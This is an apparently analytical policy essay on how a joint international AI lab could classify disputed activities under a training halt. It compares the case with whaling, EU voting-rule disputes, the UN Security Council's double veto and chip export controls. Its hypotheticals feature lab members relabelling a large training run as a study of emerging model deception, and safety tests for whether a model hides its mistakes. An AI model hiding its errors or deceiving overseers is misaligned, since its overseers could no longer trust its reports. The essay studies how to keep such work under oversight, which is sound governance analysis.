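According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspended projects can't move to review until the new body exists and agencies have published guidance. The policy gives agencies 180 days to publish the guidance in one place and 120 in another. NIH uses the shorter deadline, which passed on 17 November. A week later, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes, *Immediate*, still showed no NIH guidance. Researchers whose work stopped in mid-2025 were waiting to learn whether the ban covered it.

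### Who granted the exemptions and who could check them

Japan granted its own exemptions to the foundation that ran the hunt. Before 2014 it had to present a research plan but didn't have to convince anyone. The American rules gave the decision to the agencies that funded the research, which also had an interest in seeing it continue, but their requirements were stricter. An exception to the 2014 pause required an urgent need, and the 2017 panel compared risks with benefits. Under the 2026 policy, researchers have to show that their work isn't dangerous gain-of-function research. The funding agency still decides, after the independent body makes its recommendation.

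Only the whaling dispute reached an international court, and the judgment came more than eight years after JARPA II began. That is far too slow for a lab that can finish a training run in 100 days. The 2026 policy provides for faster checks, though nobody yet knows how well they will work. The new body should finish most reviews within 90 days, or within 30 in a declared emergency or where national security requires it. It can also audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers say the policy doesn't cover.

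### The Court's test applied to a safety training run

Suppose a halt exempts safety research, and five members of the joint lab want to finish training the successor model. They describe the remaining 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training as a study of how deception develops. They plan to save 100 checkpoints and test each for deceptive behaviour.

The run would probably pass the first part of the Court's test, since it addresses a real research question, but the second part is harder. The lab could test the checkpoints it already has from the first half of the run, which requires no training. It could also train 15 smaller models with 10²³ FLOP each, which would take a hundredth of the computation. The five might answer that this kind of deception appears only in very large models, and they could be right, just as Japan was right that some data required killing whales. They would still have to explain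 why the study needs the whole second half of the run rather than, say, another tenth. If the only reason is that the original design called for 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the safety objective doesn't explain the scale.

Suppose the members approve the run anyway. Two months later, the lab has tested six of its saved checkpoints, and most of the safety team has moved to preparing the model for ordinary use. This resembles Japan's catch of only 18 fin whales, because the lab is doing far less research than it used to justify the run. Producing a useful model wouldn't by itself disqualify the study, just as selling whale meat alone didn't disqualify Japan's program, but the lab couldn't enlarge the run to get one. By contrast, the small experiment on whether number lists can transmit exaggeration would easily qualify for the exemption, because each model it trains is needed for a specific comparison.

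The test has two weaknesses here. First, much of the evidence against JARPA II came from years of catches, whereas a training run might produce a dangerous model before anyone could compare the work with the plan. Reviewers would have to check the run in stages and be able to stop it. Second, the Court declined to judge whether Japan's objectives were worth pursuing. A well-designed study of deception might need all 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and so pass the test, yet still produce the model that four members had voted to stop. To prevent that, reviewers would also have to ask whether the knowledge is worth the risk, as the American panel did from 2017.

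## European Union disputes over which voting rule applies

The whaling case was about whether an activity qualified for an exemption. The EU's judges regularly decide which vote a measure needs when it fits two voting rules, which is closer to a joint lab's problem. Jupille's data cover how often the EU institutions fight over which rule applies, and the judgments show how a court can settle it.

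The Council usually votes on a law under one of two rules, depending on the law's legal basis. Under unanimity, any of the 27 member states can block a measure by voting against it, though not by abstaining. A qualified majority normally requires at least 55% of the states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Foreign policy mostly requires unanimity, while trade, energy and single-market laws mostly require a qualified majority. Either Hungary or Slovakia can therefore block a sanction, but the two together have only about 3% of the EU's population and can't block a trade law by themselves.

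### Two inseparable purposes: Titanium Dioxide

In 1989 the Council adopted a directive on waste from factories that make titanium dioxide, a white pigment. The directive limited pollution and made competition fairer, because factories in countries with strict waste rules had higher costs than their rivals. The European Commission had proposed basing the directive on the treaty article on the single market, which allowed a qualified majority and gave the Parliament a larger role under the cooperation procedure. The Council instead used the article on the environment, which required unanimity and let the Parliament give only an opinion. Every government supported the directive, so the dispute was about procedure.

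The Commission sued, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Commission/Council, Case C-300/89* (1991) explains the method that EU judges still use. The choice of legal basis must rest on "objective factors which are amenable to judicial review", in particular the measure's aim and content, and not simply on what an institution believes the measure is for. Judges can therefore reject the legal basis that the governments chose.

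Each side said that its preferred purpose was the directive's "centre of gravity". The Court found the two purposes inseparable, since the same limits on waste reduced pollution and evened out costs. A law with two such purposes would normally rest on both articles, but here the Court had to choose one. Using both would always have required the Council to act unanimously, and this would have defeated the point of the cooperation procedure, which was meant to give the Parliament more influence.

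The Court of Justice chose the single market article. The treaty already made environmental protection part of every other policy, so an environmental aim alone didn't require a law to be based on the environment article. Different national waste rules could distort competition, and removing such distortions was part of creating the single market. The market article also required the Commission's proposals to start from a high level of environmental protection, so a law based on it could still reduce pollution effectively.

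The Court annulled the directive in June 1991, about 20 months after the Commission sued. The Commission proposed a replacement that October, and the new directive, based on the single-market article, appeared at the end of 1992, according to a legislative history by the environmental think tank IEEP (2022).

### A split decision: the Armenia agreement

The EU signed a broad partnership agreement with Armenia in 2017. The agreement created several joint bodies, and the Council had to settle the EU's position on their rules of procedure. Nine of the agreement's 386 articles concern political dialogue, domestic reform and cooperation on foreign and security policy.

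In 2018 the Court ruled against a unanimous vote in a very similar case about Kazakhstan. Ghazaryan (2022) writes that the Commission then considered it safe to drop the foreign-policy article from its Armenia proposal. The governments' ambassadors responded by splitting the decision into one part for the nine articles, which needed unanimity, and another for the rest of the agreement, which needed a qualified majority. The Council adopted both parts in February 2020, and the Commission sued in April.

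The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 2 September 2021* (2021) gives the general rule. If a measure has two purposes or components and one is clearly the main one, the main one determines the legal basis and therefore the voting rule. If the two are inseparable and neither is secondary, the measure rests, as an exception, on the legal bases for both, unless their procedures are incompatible. The Court gave a measure's aims and its content equal priority, although the Council had argued that judges should look at the aims first.

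Most of the agreement is about trade, transport and development. The nine articles are mainly declarations of intent, with no programme of action or concrete terms for cooperation. France pointed to the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh, and the Court accepted that context can matter, but the agreement contains no specific measure to address the conflict. Foreign policy was therefore secondary. The Court held that the Council could split the decision only if the agreement as a whole had distinct components that matched the different legal bases. It annulled both parts but maintained their effects until the Council adopted a new decision.

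The Council split the decision, which gave every government a veto over part of it and so raised the voting threshold. Engineers who split a training run want the opposite, but the Court's reasoning also counts against them. A judge who classified the work as a whole would count the 13 short runs in the earlier example as one, because together they produce a single model.

### The frozen Russian assets

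In 2022 the EU froze the Russian central bank's assets in Europe, worth up to €210 billion, as a sanction. All member states had to agree to renew the freeze every six months, and Hungary had threatened to refuse. On 12 December 2025 the Council adopted a second ban on moving the assets, this time under Article 122(1) of the EU's treaty, which allows "measures appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified majority. According to LaPresse (2025), 25 states voted in favour and two, Hungary and Slovakia, voted against. European Pravda's *Orbán calls vote to ban the return of Russia's frozen assets* (2025) reports that ambassadors had opened the written vote only the day before.

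The Council of the European Union gave its official reasons in *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025). The war had already left annual growth in the median member state 1.9 percentage points below the forecast in 2022 and 2023. If Russia recovered the money, it would probably spend it on the war and on sabotage, cyberattacks and drone flights inside the EU. This would raise costs for European governments and companies, so the Council concluded that the ban protects the economy.

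Critics consider this a relabelled sanction. In Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025), Leichsenring and Popp point out that the new ban is nearly identical to the old one, and they ask why it should count as punishing Russia under one article and as protecting the economy under another. They add that the Commission presented it as part of a plan to finance Ukraine, and that the EU had never before based a sanction on Article 122. A commenter, Bruno Striebel, replied that the Court has allowed laws outside the foreign-policy rules to pursue foreign-policy aims, and that it hasn't yet interpreted the current version of the clause that separates the two. Leichsenring accepted that such laws can have a foreign-policy aim as long as it isn't the main one.

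The critics seem to have the better argument under the Court's method. The ban ends only when Russia stops the war, pays reparations and no longer poses a serious risk to Europe's economy, and the first two conditions look like demands on a sanctioned state. The Council can answer that even the reparations condition has an economic purpose, because the EU would otherwise have to help pay for Ukraine's reconstruction. A court could accept that, but the same reasoning would make almost any foreign-policy measure count as economic.

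The new legal basis also changed what happens if the states disagree. Under the sanctions rules, one state could end the freeze by refusing to renew it. Now the freeze ends only if the Commission proposes ending it and a qualified majority agrees. In a joint lab, a halt that expired unless members renewed it would be much weaker than one that lasted until they voted to lift it, even if both covered the same activities.

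Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, reports that four supporters, Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta, added a statement that the vote shouldn't become a precedent for avoiding unanimity. But the Council was already using Article 122 more often. It based five regulations on the article in the 12 years after the current treaties took effect, then six in 2022 and 2023, and two in 2025.

Hungary has challenged the asset regulation at the Court of Justice, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Case before the General Court of the European Union Case C-186/26* (2026). O'Kane (2026) explains in *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* that the bank has brought its own case and also argues that the Council had to act unanimously. Neither case appears to have produced a judgment by early December 2026. Hungary sued while Viktor Orbán was prime minister,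 and the government that replaced his could withdraw the case, as Poland withdrew its challenge to an earlier energy regulation. The Commission must finish its first review of the freeze by the end of December.

### The phase-out of Russian gas

On 26 January 2026 the Council adopted a law that gradually bans imports of Russian gas. Hungary and Slovakia voted against it and Bulgaria abstained, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary to challenge EU ban on Russian gas imports at European Court* (2026). The ban would force Hungary to cancel a 15-year contract with Gazprom for 4.5 billion cubic metres a year. The law is based on the treaty articles on trade and energy, so a qualified majority was enough. Unlike the asset freeze, it also needed the Parliament's approval.

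Hungary sued on 2 February. Its foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, argued that the EU can ban energy imports only through sanctions, which require unanimity, as IENE's *Hungary Challenges EU Ban on Russian Gas at European Court of Justice* (2026) reports. Another minister, János Bóka, called the law a sanction "disguised as a trade measure", in a post quoted by chnewzz (2026). Hungary also claims that the law violates each state's right to choose its energy sources and is disproportionate, given how much Russian energy Hungary uses, according to MLex's *Hungary challenges EU law phasing out Russian gas imports* (2026). Slovakia announced a challenge too.

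The law's supporters can reply that Russia has used its gas as a weapon, and that ending a dangerous dependence is ordinary energy policy. Russia supplied about 40% of the EU's imported gas before 2022 and still supplied about 13% in 2025. Hungary's complaint is probably weaker here than in the asset case, because the gas law sets dates for ending imports, while the asset regulation sets conditions that Russia must meet. But the law singles out one country during a war, so foreign policy is clearly one of its purposes, and the Court will have to decide how important that purpose is. A Hungarian minister expected the case to last one to two years.

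### The SAFE defence loans

The dispute over Security Action for Europe (SAFE) is about the Parliament's influence. SAFE offers member states up to €150 billion in loans for joint defence purchases, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*. The Council adopted it in May 2025 under Article 122, which gives the Parliament no vote. The Parliament wanted Article 173, on industrial policy, which would have required its approval. The Council decides by qualified majority under either article, so no single member state has a veto.

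The Parliament sued in August 2025 on two grounds. It argues that SAFE's aim and content belong to industrial policy for the defence sector, and that the Council didn't adequately explain its choice of article, according to a note by the Council's lawyers (Council of the European Union, *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union C-560/25*, 2025). The case for Article 122 is that states were under acute economic pressure from higher defence spending and at risk of supply disruptions, according to Finabel (2026), a research organisation for European armies. The Parliament's own research service, EPRS (2025), notes that Article 122 has won praise for letting the EU react quickly in a crisis.

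The Parliament supports SAFE's aims and didn't ask the Court to suspend the loans, according to RBC-Ukraine. The EU has therefore continued to approve them. Euronews' *Brussels approves Hungary’s €5.4bn defence loan* (2026) reported the last approval of the first round on 28 October, 14 months after the Parliament sued. If the Parliament wins, the Court will probably let existing loans stand, as it did with the Armenia decisions, so the ruling would mainly affect the next emergency measure.

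| Measure | Vote in the Council | What the challenger wants | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset freeze, 12 December 2025 | Qualified majority, 25 to 2 | Unanimity | In force, no judgment found |
| Gas phase-out, 26 January 2026 | Qualified majority, 2 against and 1 abstaining | Unanimity | In force, no judgment found |
| SAFE loans, 27 May 2025 | Qualified majority, no vote for the Parliament | Approval by the Parliament as well | In force, no judgment found |

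### A 2026 case that the judges refused to decide

One voting dispute ended in 2026 without settling whether a committee could exclude Hungary from a vote. In May 2024, Hungary abstained on a plan to spend profits from the frozen assets on support for Ukraine. The next month, a committee allocated the first instalment to Ukraine's armed forces and excluded Hungary from the vote because it had abstained. Hungary sued in August 2024, arguing that the exclusion broke the voting rules.

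Two years later the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, dismissed the case. The press release *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-457/24* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) explains that EU judges generally have no jurisdiction over foreign policy. Because the committee had made a political or strategic choice, the judges couldn't even examine whether it had followed the correct procedure.

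A joint lab could easily create the same gap if its charter barred its judges from reviewing "strategic" or national-security decisions. A majority could then exclude a member from a vote on military use, and nobody could review the exclusion. To prevent this, the judges would need authority over voting rules even where they had none over the policy being voted on.

### What a joint lab could take from the EU

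The EU's method would solve one of the main problems in the example charter, which lets five members settle an activity's label by vote. In the titanium case, the Court overruled the Council even though the whole Council had accepted the environment article. Published reasons also help members predict how judges will treat the next dispute. After the Kazakhstan ruling, for example, the Commission knew which article to leave out.

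Slow rulings are the biggest obstacle. The Armenia case took 16 months, long enough for the lab to repeat the successor's 100-day training run almost five times. EU judges can suspend a measure in urgent cases, but otherwise it normally stays in force until they rule. A late ruling can still be useful for a loan scheme or a committee's rules, because the Council can adopt them again in the correct way, but after a late ruling on a training run the lab would already have a finished model. If the judges annulled the vote but kept its effects, as in the Armenia case, the members who had wanted to continue would get everything they had asked for. The judges would need the power to order the lab to seal or delete the new weights.

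Secrecy makes it harder to judge the aim of an activity. EU judges mostly work from published laws, but in a lab the main evidence of aim would be an experiment plan written by people who wanted it approved. Judges would therefore also need the computer logs, the researchers' messages and a record of who received the model.

Giving the judges this evidence wouldn't be enough if the other members couldn't see it. In *Bukla (C-26/25)*, Matevžič (2026) describes a similar problem in Hungary, where the authorities can expel foreigners on the basis of classified security opinions. The judges can read the files, but the people concerned can't, so they have no way to challenge the allegations. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, where Matevžič works, argues that this violates EU law. In a lab, the members who voted for a halt would need at least a summary of the evidence. Otherwise, only the staff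 who ran the experiment could explain the logs to the judges.

Members who lose an argument over classification may also retaliate elsewhere. Kreilinger warns that states opposed to the asset freeze could veto other EU decisions that require unanimity. The EU's later €90 billion loan to Ukraine gave them a chance to do so, because it first required a unanimous change to the budget, according to the Max Planck Society's *Frozen assets*. In the lab, five members who finished a training run by relabelling it would still need seven votes to deploy the result. The four who had wanted the halt could block deployment, and might do so even if the model turned out to be safe.

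### The main-purpose test applied to a training run

Suppose that during a halt on training, the lab's managers propose more reinforcement learning on long programming tasks for the finished trillion-weight model, using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They want to learn whether the model starts hiding its mistakes as it becomes more capable. They also expect it to get much better at programming. Four members say this is training and the halt forbids it, while five say it is a safety test.

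Counting computation would be misleading because testing would almost always count as secondary, even in a run that existed only for the tests. If the lab saved 20 checkpoints and gave each one 1,000 test tasks of 100,000 tokens, the tests would take 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the total. In the Armenia case, the Court noted that the foreign-policy articles were few, but it also relied on how little they committed anyone to do. Judges in a lab could likewise look at the plan's commitments.

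If the plan said only that staff would "watch for deception", without scheduling tests or specifying a result that would stop the run, the safety purpose would be as vague as the agreement's nine articles. If the programming team was also due to receive the finished model, capability would clearly be the main purpose, and the halt would apply.

The answer changes if the plan requires tests at all 20 checkpoints, ends the run once the model hides more than a set share of its mistakes, and seals the weights afterwards. Nobody would get a better AI programmer from the run, so its main purpose would be safety testing. The run could still be far larger than necessary, because the main-purpose test doesn't limit size. To limit it, the lab would need a test similar to the one the International Court of Justice used when it considered whether the scale of Japan's whaling was reasonable for its research.

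The hardest plan to classify has the same tests and stopping rule, but the programming team receives the model at the end. The five members would say the two purposes are inseparable, because the same training serves both. If the judges agreed, they couldn't apply both voting rules, since four votes stop training but five allow an evaluation to continue. Following the titanium judgment, they might ask whether the safety purpose could still be achieved under the rule for training. If the charter let members approve safety experiments during a halt, the judges could classify the run as training and the researchers could apply for that approval.

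The judges should also question whether the purposes are inseparable. In the titanium case, nobody could limit the factories' waste without affecting their costs. Here the lab could run every test and then seal the weights, so handing the model to the programming team is a separate decision. The five members would have to explain what the safety research gains from that handover.

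## Who classifies a disputed activity and what applies until they decide

EU judges can overrule the governments on which voting rule applies to a measure, but their ruling may come more than a year later. Many other international bodies leave the question to a vote or to the chair. Their founders then have to decide how large a majority is needed to choose between voting rules, a problem the founders of the United Nations faced in 1945.

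### The double veto in the Security Council

Article 27 of the UN Charter gives the Security Council one voting rule for procedural matters, such as the order of the agenda, and another for all other decisions, but the Charter doesn't define "procedural". At first, any seven of the eleven members could settle a procedural matter. All other decisions needed seven votes including those of the five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China), which gave each of the five a veto. A 1965 amendment enlarged the Council to fifteen members and raised the required votes from seven to nine.

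At the San Francisco conference that drew up the Charter, other delegations asked how the Security Council would decide whether a matter was procedural when this was in doubt. The great powers answered in a joint statement, reprinted in *Article 27*, an official United Nations study of the Council's practice. They listed some procedural matters, including creating subsidiary bodies and inviting others to take part in a debate. They said investigations were not procedural, because an investigation could eventually lead to enforcement. They thought important doubtful cases were unlikely, but if one arose, all five permanent members would have to agree that it was procedural.

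A permanent member could therefore use a double veto, first on the proposal to treat a resolution as procedural and then on the resolution itself. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Is the process for recommending an SG a “procedural” or a “substantive” question?*, quote a Polish delegate's summary that "whether the matter is procedural or not is not a procedural matter". They add that a permanent member has never had to give convincing grounds for its view.

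The Council voted on the label five times by 1950 and once more in 1959. The votes are for, against and abstaining.

| Proposal | Vote to call it procedural | President | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Spain on the Council's list of questions, June 1946 | 8–2–1 | Mexico | Not procedural |
| Postpone two membership applications, August 1946 | 5–4–2 | Poland | Not procedural |
| Refer Greek border incidents to the General Assembly, 1947 | 8–2–1 | Soviet Union | Not procedural |
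| Set up a sub-committee on Czechoslovakia, 1948 | 8–2–1 | France | Not procedural |
| Invite the People's Republic of China to a debate, 1950 | 9–1–1 | Britain | Procedural |
| Set up a sub-committee on Laos, 1959 | 10–1–0 | Italy | Procedural |

Permanent members voted against the procedural label every time, and the outcome depended on the president's ruling. Under the Council's rules, a president's ruling stands unless the members overrule it. In 1948 the French president followed the San Francisco statement and ruled that the Soviet vote had settled the matter. Six members voted to overrule him, one short of the seven they needed.

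Two years later the same rule was used against a permanent member. The Republic of China, which had lost the mainland to the Communists but still held China's seat, voted against calling the invitation procedural. The British president ruled that it was procedural anyway. The Chinese delegate called this illegal and offered to take it to the International Court of Justice. The president put the challenge to a vote, nobody voted either way, and the ruling stood.

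The sub-committee on Laos closely resembled the one on Czechoslovakia but was classified the opposite way. Supporters said that the Council was only creating a subsidiary body, the Soviet Union said that it was starting an investigation, and both could cite the San Francisco statement. A later volume of the United Nations' *Article 27* records that three permanent members backed the Italian president's ruling and that nobody asked for a vote on it.

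It isn't clear how much of the double veto is left. In 2015 Sievers and Daws thought the Laos case had made it uncertain. In *Eight points on ‘preliminary question’ or ‘double veto’* (2020), they call it firmly established that a permanent member can veto classifying a matter as procedural, and note that no vote on a resolution since 1959 has required the Council to settle that classification explicitly. The two late cases suggest that an isolated permanent member can lose if the president and nearly everyone else disagree with it.

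Disputes also became rarer because the members gradually agreed on how to classify many decisions. In 1948 a United Nations sub-committee reviewed 98 decisions that the Council might take, and the General Assembly then recommended treating 35 categories as procedural. Precedent settled others. When the Council called an emergency session of the Assembly over the Congo in 1960, the Soviet Union objected that this needed the permanent members' agreement. The Council has now made eight such referrals. Russia couldn't veto the latest, over Ukraine in February 2022, because these referrals count as procedural, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026).

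### How the General Assembly raised the threshold on China's seat

In the General Assembly, "important questions" need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Article 18 of the United Nations Charter lists some of them, such as the budget and the expulsion of members, and lets a simple majority add further categories. According to a United Nations legal opinion, the Assembly can't change the required majorities because the Charter sets them.

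In December 1961 the UN General Assembly's resolution *Representation of China in the United Nations* made any proposal to change China's representation an important question, which requires a two-thirds majority of those voting. The resolution itself passed by 61 votes to 34, with 7 abstentions, which was three votes short of two-thirds.

The states that opposed seating the People's Republic would need this rule only if they lost their majority. The Assembly reaffirmed it in 1969 by 71 votes to 48, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Representation in the United Nations*. In 1970 a proposal to seat the People's Republic received 51 votes to 49 but failed because it needed 67.

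The next year, the Assembly voted 59 to 55 against keeping the two-thirds requirement, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly*. The People's Republic then won the seat by 76 to 35, which was just over two-thirds anyway. The two sides again disagreed about how to classify the decision. United Nations records show that the losing delegation called the change of rule a flagrant violation of the Charter, which requires two-thirds to expel a member. Its opponents called it a question of credentials, because they were only choosing which government represented an existing member.

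A joint lab could copy Article 18 by letting five members add to the list of activities that need a deployment vote, but not remove any that the charter names. That would stop five members from relabelling a public release. It wouldn't help three members who disagreed with six others about an activity the charter didn't name, because the six would have no reason to add it to the list.

### Treating a doubtful question as the stricter kind

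Two later treaties have a default rule for doubtful questions. The Law of the Sea Convention created the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining. Its Council decides some questions by simple majority, others by larger majorities, and a few, such as how to share the proceeds, by consensus. Under Article 161, when members disagree about which rule applies, the Council uses the one that requires the highest majority, or consensus, unless it decides otherwise by that majority or by consensus.

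Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule. If it is unclear whether a question is one of substance, it is treated as one unless the members decide otherwise by the majority required for questions of substance. In the convention's 41-member Executive Council, that majority is two-thirds of all members, or 28. Any 14 members can therefore keep a disputed question classified as one of substance and then block it.

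This is a double veto held by a group of 14 instead of one great power. Where the Seabed Authority's stricter rule is consensus, even one state can use this veto. Neither clause requires objectors to show that their doubt is reasonable. These defaults make it very hard for a majority to avoid a special threshold, but they also let a determined minority slow ordinary business.

### Intelsat's chair and one-vote rule

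Intelsat's Board of Governors, which managed the satellite system, gave the decision to its chair. Two-thirds of the governors present and voting could overrule the chair, according to the treaty text in *Article IX* on the website of Japan's space agency, JAXA. With 20 governors voting, overruling the chair took 14 votes, so seven governors could uphold a decision.

On substantive questions, governors' votes were weighted mainly by how much their countries used the system, and no governor could hold more than 40% of the total. A proposal could pass with two-thirds of the weighted vote from at least four governors, or with the support of all but three governors regardless of weight. But each governor had one equal vote on whether a question was substantive. The United States, which could hold 40% of the weighted vote on a satellite contract, therefore had only one of about 20 votes on whether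 that contract was a substantive question.

Whether classification votes are weighted by equity or split equally among founders would also matter a great deal in Forethought's plan, where the allies' influence depends on which decisions need two-thirds. If the votes were weighted by equity and needed only a simple majority, the United States could use its 52% to classify a deployment as an ordinary decision. If each founder had one vote, the United States would need allies to support that classification.

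Intelsat's Assembly of Parties, where all member states sat, had a weaker safeguard. According to the text reproduced by Law Insider, an online collection of legal texts, a simple majority of those present and voting could decide whether a matter was procedural. A majority too small to pass a substantive proposal could therefore classify it as procedural and pass it.

### Thirty-day changes in the MIRI draft

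The UN and Intelsat clauses assume that members can wait for a meeting. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has a procedure for when they can't. The head of the technical body can make an urgent change to the training limits, but it expires after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council would begin with only the United States and China, partly because a small group can change the rules quickly.

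An expert can therefore act first, but needs the governments' agreement to make a lasting rule. If a joint lab copied the procedure, its director could stop a disputed training run on the first day, and the members would have a month to confirm the order. The number of votes needed to confirm it would matter more than the director's powers. If confirmation took five votes, the five members who wanted the run could let the order lapse. If it took four, the same number as a halt, the order would last as long as the supporters of a halt stayed united.

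### Five ways to settle a label under the example charter

The example charter requires four votes for a halt, five for an ordinary decision and seven for a deployment. The table shows what happens depending on who the members choose to classify a disputed activity.

| Who classifies | Who can escape a special threshold | Who can block routine work |
|---|---|---|
| A simple majority | Any five | No group smaller than five |
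| Seven votes to leave the stricter class | Any seven | Any three, by calling it deployment |
| The chair, unless six overrule | Any six, or five including the chair | Any five, or four including the chair |
| An expert panel | Whoever controls the appointments or the evidence | The same |
| A court | Nobody by votes alone, but work may finish before the ruling | Nobody by votes alone, but a lawsuit may cause delay |

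The seven-vote rule protects the deployment threshold exactly, since the three members who could block a deployment can also keep an activity classified as deployment. It fits a halt less well, because imposing a halt takes four votes but three members could then extend it to any arguable case, even if the fourth thought the disputed work should continue. Requiring six votes to exempt an activity from a halt would fix this, because four members would again have to agree to keep the activity halted.

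With an Intelsat-style chair, six members can always avoid a deployment vote. In the earlier dispute over the ministries' "extended test", the six supporters would win whatever the chair thought, because they could overrule a chair who opposed the test and the three opponents couldn't overrule one who favoured it. Raising the number needed to overrule to seven would help the opponents only when the chair sided with them. In a five-to-four dispute over a halt, the chair decides the result because five votes aren't enough to overrule. A rotating chair would give members a reason to wait for a friendly one, since rulings could vary with the chair, much as the Security Council's varied with its president.

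An expert panel could judge technical claims better than nine diplomats, but the members still have to appoint it. If five members can choose all the experts, they can choose ones who share their view. If appointments take seven votes, three members can leave the panel empty. Each member could instead nominate one expert in advance, and the lab could draw three of the nine by lot for each dispute. If the experts voted as their governments would, and the governments split five to four, the majority would win in 50 of the 84 possible draws, or about 60%, whereas it would always win if all nine experts sat. Experts who judged honestly would do better than that, and even if they didn't, the uncertainty would make it harder to plan a project around a favourable ruling.

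A court would be the best protection against both kinds of abuse if it had access to the lab's records, but it would probably be too slow to decide first. An expert panel could decide within days, and a court could review its decision later. The members would still need a rule for the days before the panel decides.

### Why "apply the stricter rule" is ambiguous in a lab

The voting rules in the sea and chemical weapons treaties can be ranked by the size of the majority they require. A joint lab can't rank its rules so easily, because a halt takes the fewest votes to impose but has the strictest effect.

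Suppose the lab's staff use an unreleased model that updates its weights every night based on their work. The updates are training, and the charter might also count the daily use as deployment. Four members have voted for a two-month halt. A clause copied from the Law of the Sea Convention would apply the rule that requires the highest majority, which is the deployment vote. If two of the four made an exception for this project and joined the other five, their seven votes would approve the use, and the model would keep training during the halt.

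If the whole project were classified as training, the updates would stop for two months, but five members could then restart everything as an ordinary decision, without a deployment vote. The charter would have to apply both rules, making the updates wait until the halt ended and requiring seven votes for the use. The lab could also switch off the updates and ask for a vote on the use alone.

Stopping an activity may not be the cautious choice. If a model that hospitals already use starts recommending dangerous doses, a halt on all weight changes would prevent engineers from repairing it while it stayed in service. The safer default would be to return to an older version, or take the model out of service, until the members had classified the repair.

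### Stop, continue under a cap or decide quickly

Choosing a default means comparing two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that the activity really belongs under the stricter rule, *H* the harm from wrongly letting it continue until the ruling, and *D* the cost of wrongly delaying it. Stopping is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, or

*p* > *D* / (*H* + *D*)

If wrongly continuing a disputed activity would be nine times as bad as wrongly stopping it, the lab should stop whenever the chance that continuing is wrong is above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the chance has to be above 50%. Members who disagree about a model's dangers will also disagree about *H*, the harm of wrongly continuing, so they couldn't use the formula to settle each case. It is more useful for sorting types of activity in advance.

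| Disputed activity | If it wrongly continues | If it wrongly stops | Default until the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of the successor's training run | The lab may finish a model that members voted to stop | Chips stand idle, and the run resumes from a checkpoint | Stop |
| Publishing a dataset that a blocked model wrote | Nobody can recall the data | Users wait | Stop |
| Staff use of a finished model to find bugs in the lab's software | The lab gains some unapproved work | Flaws stay open to attackers | Continue under a cap |
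| Small safety experiment that changes weights | The lab has altered weights that it can seal | Research waits | Continue under a cap, with the weights sealed |
| Repair of a model already in use | The repair may add new abilities | Users face the fault or lose the model | Decide within hours |

A cap suits work whose risk grows with its size. For a large training run, a cap is almost the same as stopping. With 50 days of the successor's training left, the run would reach a cap of 1% of the remaining computation after half a day. But a cap on computation does little to limit small, fast projects. Once the data exist, the successor's chips could train the 32-billion-weight student from the earlier distillation example in under a minute. For such projects, the cap has to limit who may use the result, or the lab has to wait for a ruling before it starts.

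If a panel had to rule within 72 hours, a wrongly stopped run would lose only three days. If the run continued during that time, it would complete 6% of the remaining training. Opponents could still delay a run for a month by raising ten disputes in a row, so the panel would need to treat similar activities alike and refuse to reopen a question without new facts.

When a deadline passes without a decision, the default outcome also favours one side. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can demand a surprise inspection of another, and the Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it by a three-quarters majority. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead, which favours the state that requested it. Intelsat's first agreements favoured members that wanted to build. According to Forethought, decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts or launches needed 12.5% of votes on top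 of the American share, but only 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so with their support the United States could proceed after two months without any European votes.

If a disputed training run could resume whenever the panel missed its deadline, the five members who wanted it would have a reason to withhold documents until time ran out. If the run stayed stopped, the four opponents would have a reason to delay the ruling. The charter could discourage both tactics with a rule that whichever side withholds evidence loses, but the lab's staff hold most of the evidence and may not belong to either side. When nobody is clearly at fault, whether an activity continues should again depend on the harm. The successor's run should stay stopped until the panel rules, and the staff should be able to keep looking for bugs under the cap.

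## Drafting clauses that are hard to circumvent

A panel with 72 hours to classify an activity will do better if the charter leaves few cases open to argument. Drafters can count related activities together, so that splitting a project gains nothing, and judge an activity by its effect instead of its name. They can add a general clause to a list and ban acts meant to evade the rule. They can also require notice before an activity starts and set dates for revising the limits. The United States has used most of these methods since 2022 to try to keep advanced AI chips from Chinese companies, and the chip makers' responses are public.

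### The 2022 thresholds and the A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted chips that met two conditions. The first was a processing performance of at least 4,800, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 15,840. The second condition was the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, for which ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second.

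The drafters had anticipated some ways around the rule. The speed limit covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the forbidden speed, so a company couldn't sell a fast chip with a software lock that the buyer could remove. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the rule also applied to the combined performance of all the chips on one circuit board. Three chips with a performance of 2,000 each would count as 6,000 and need a licence.

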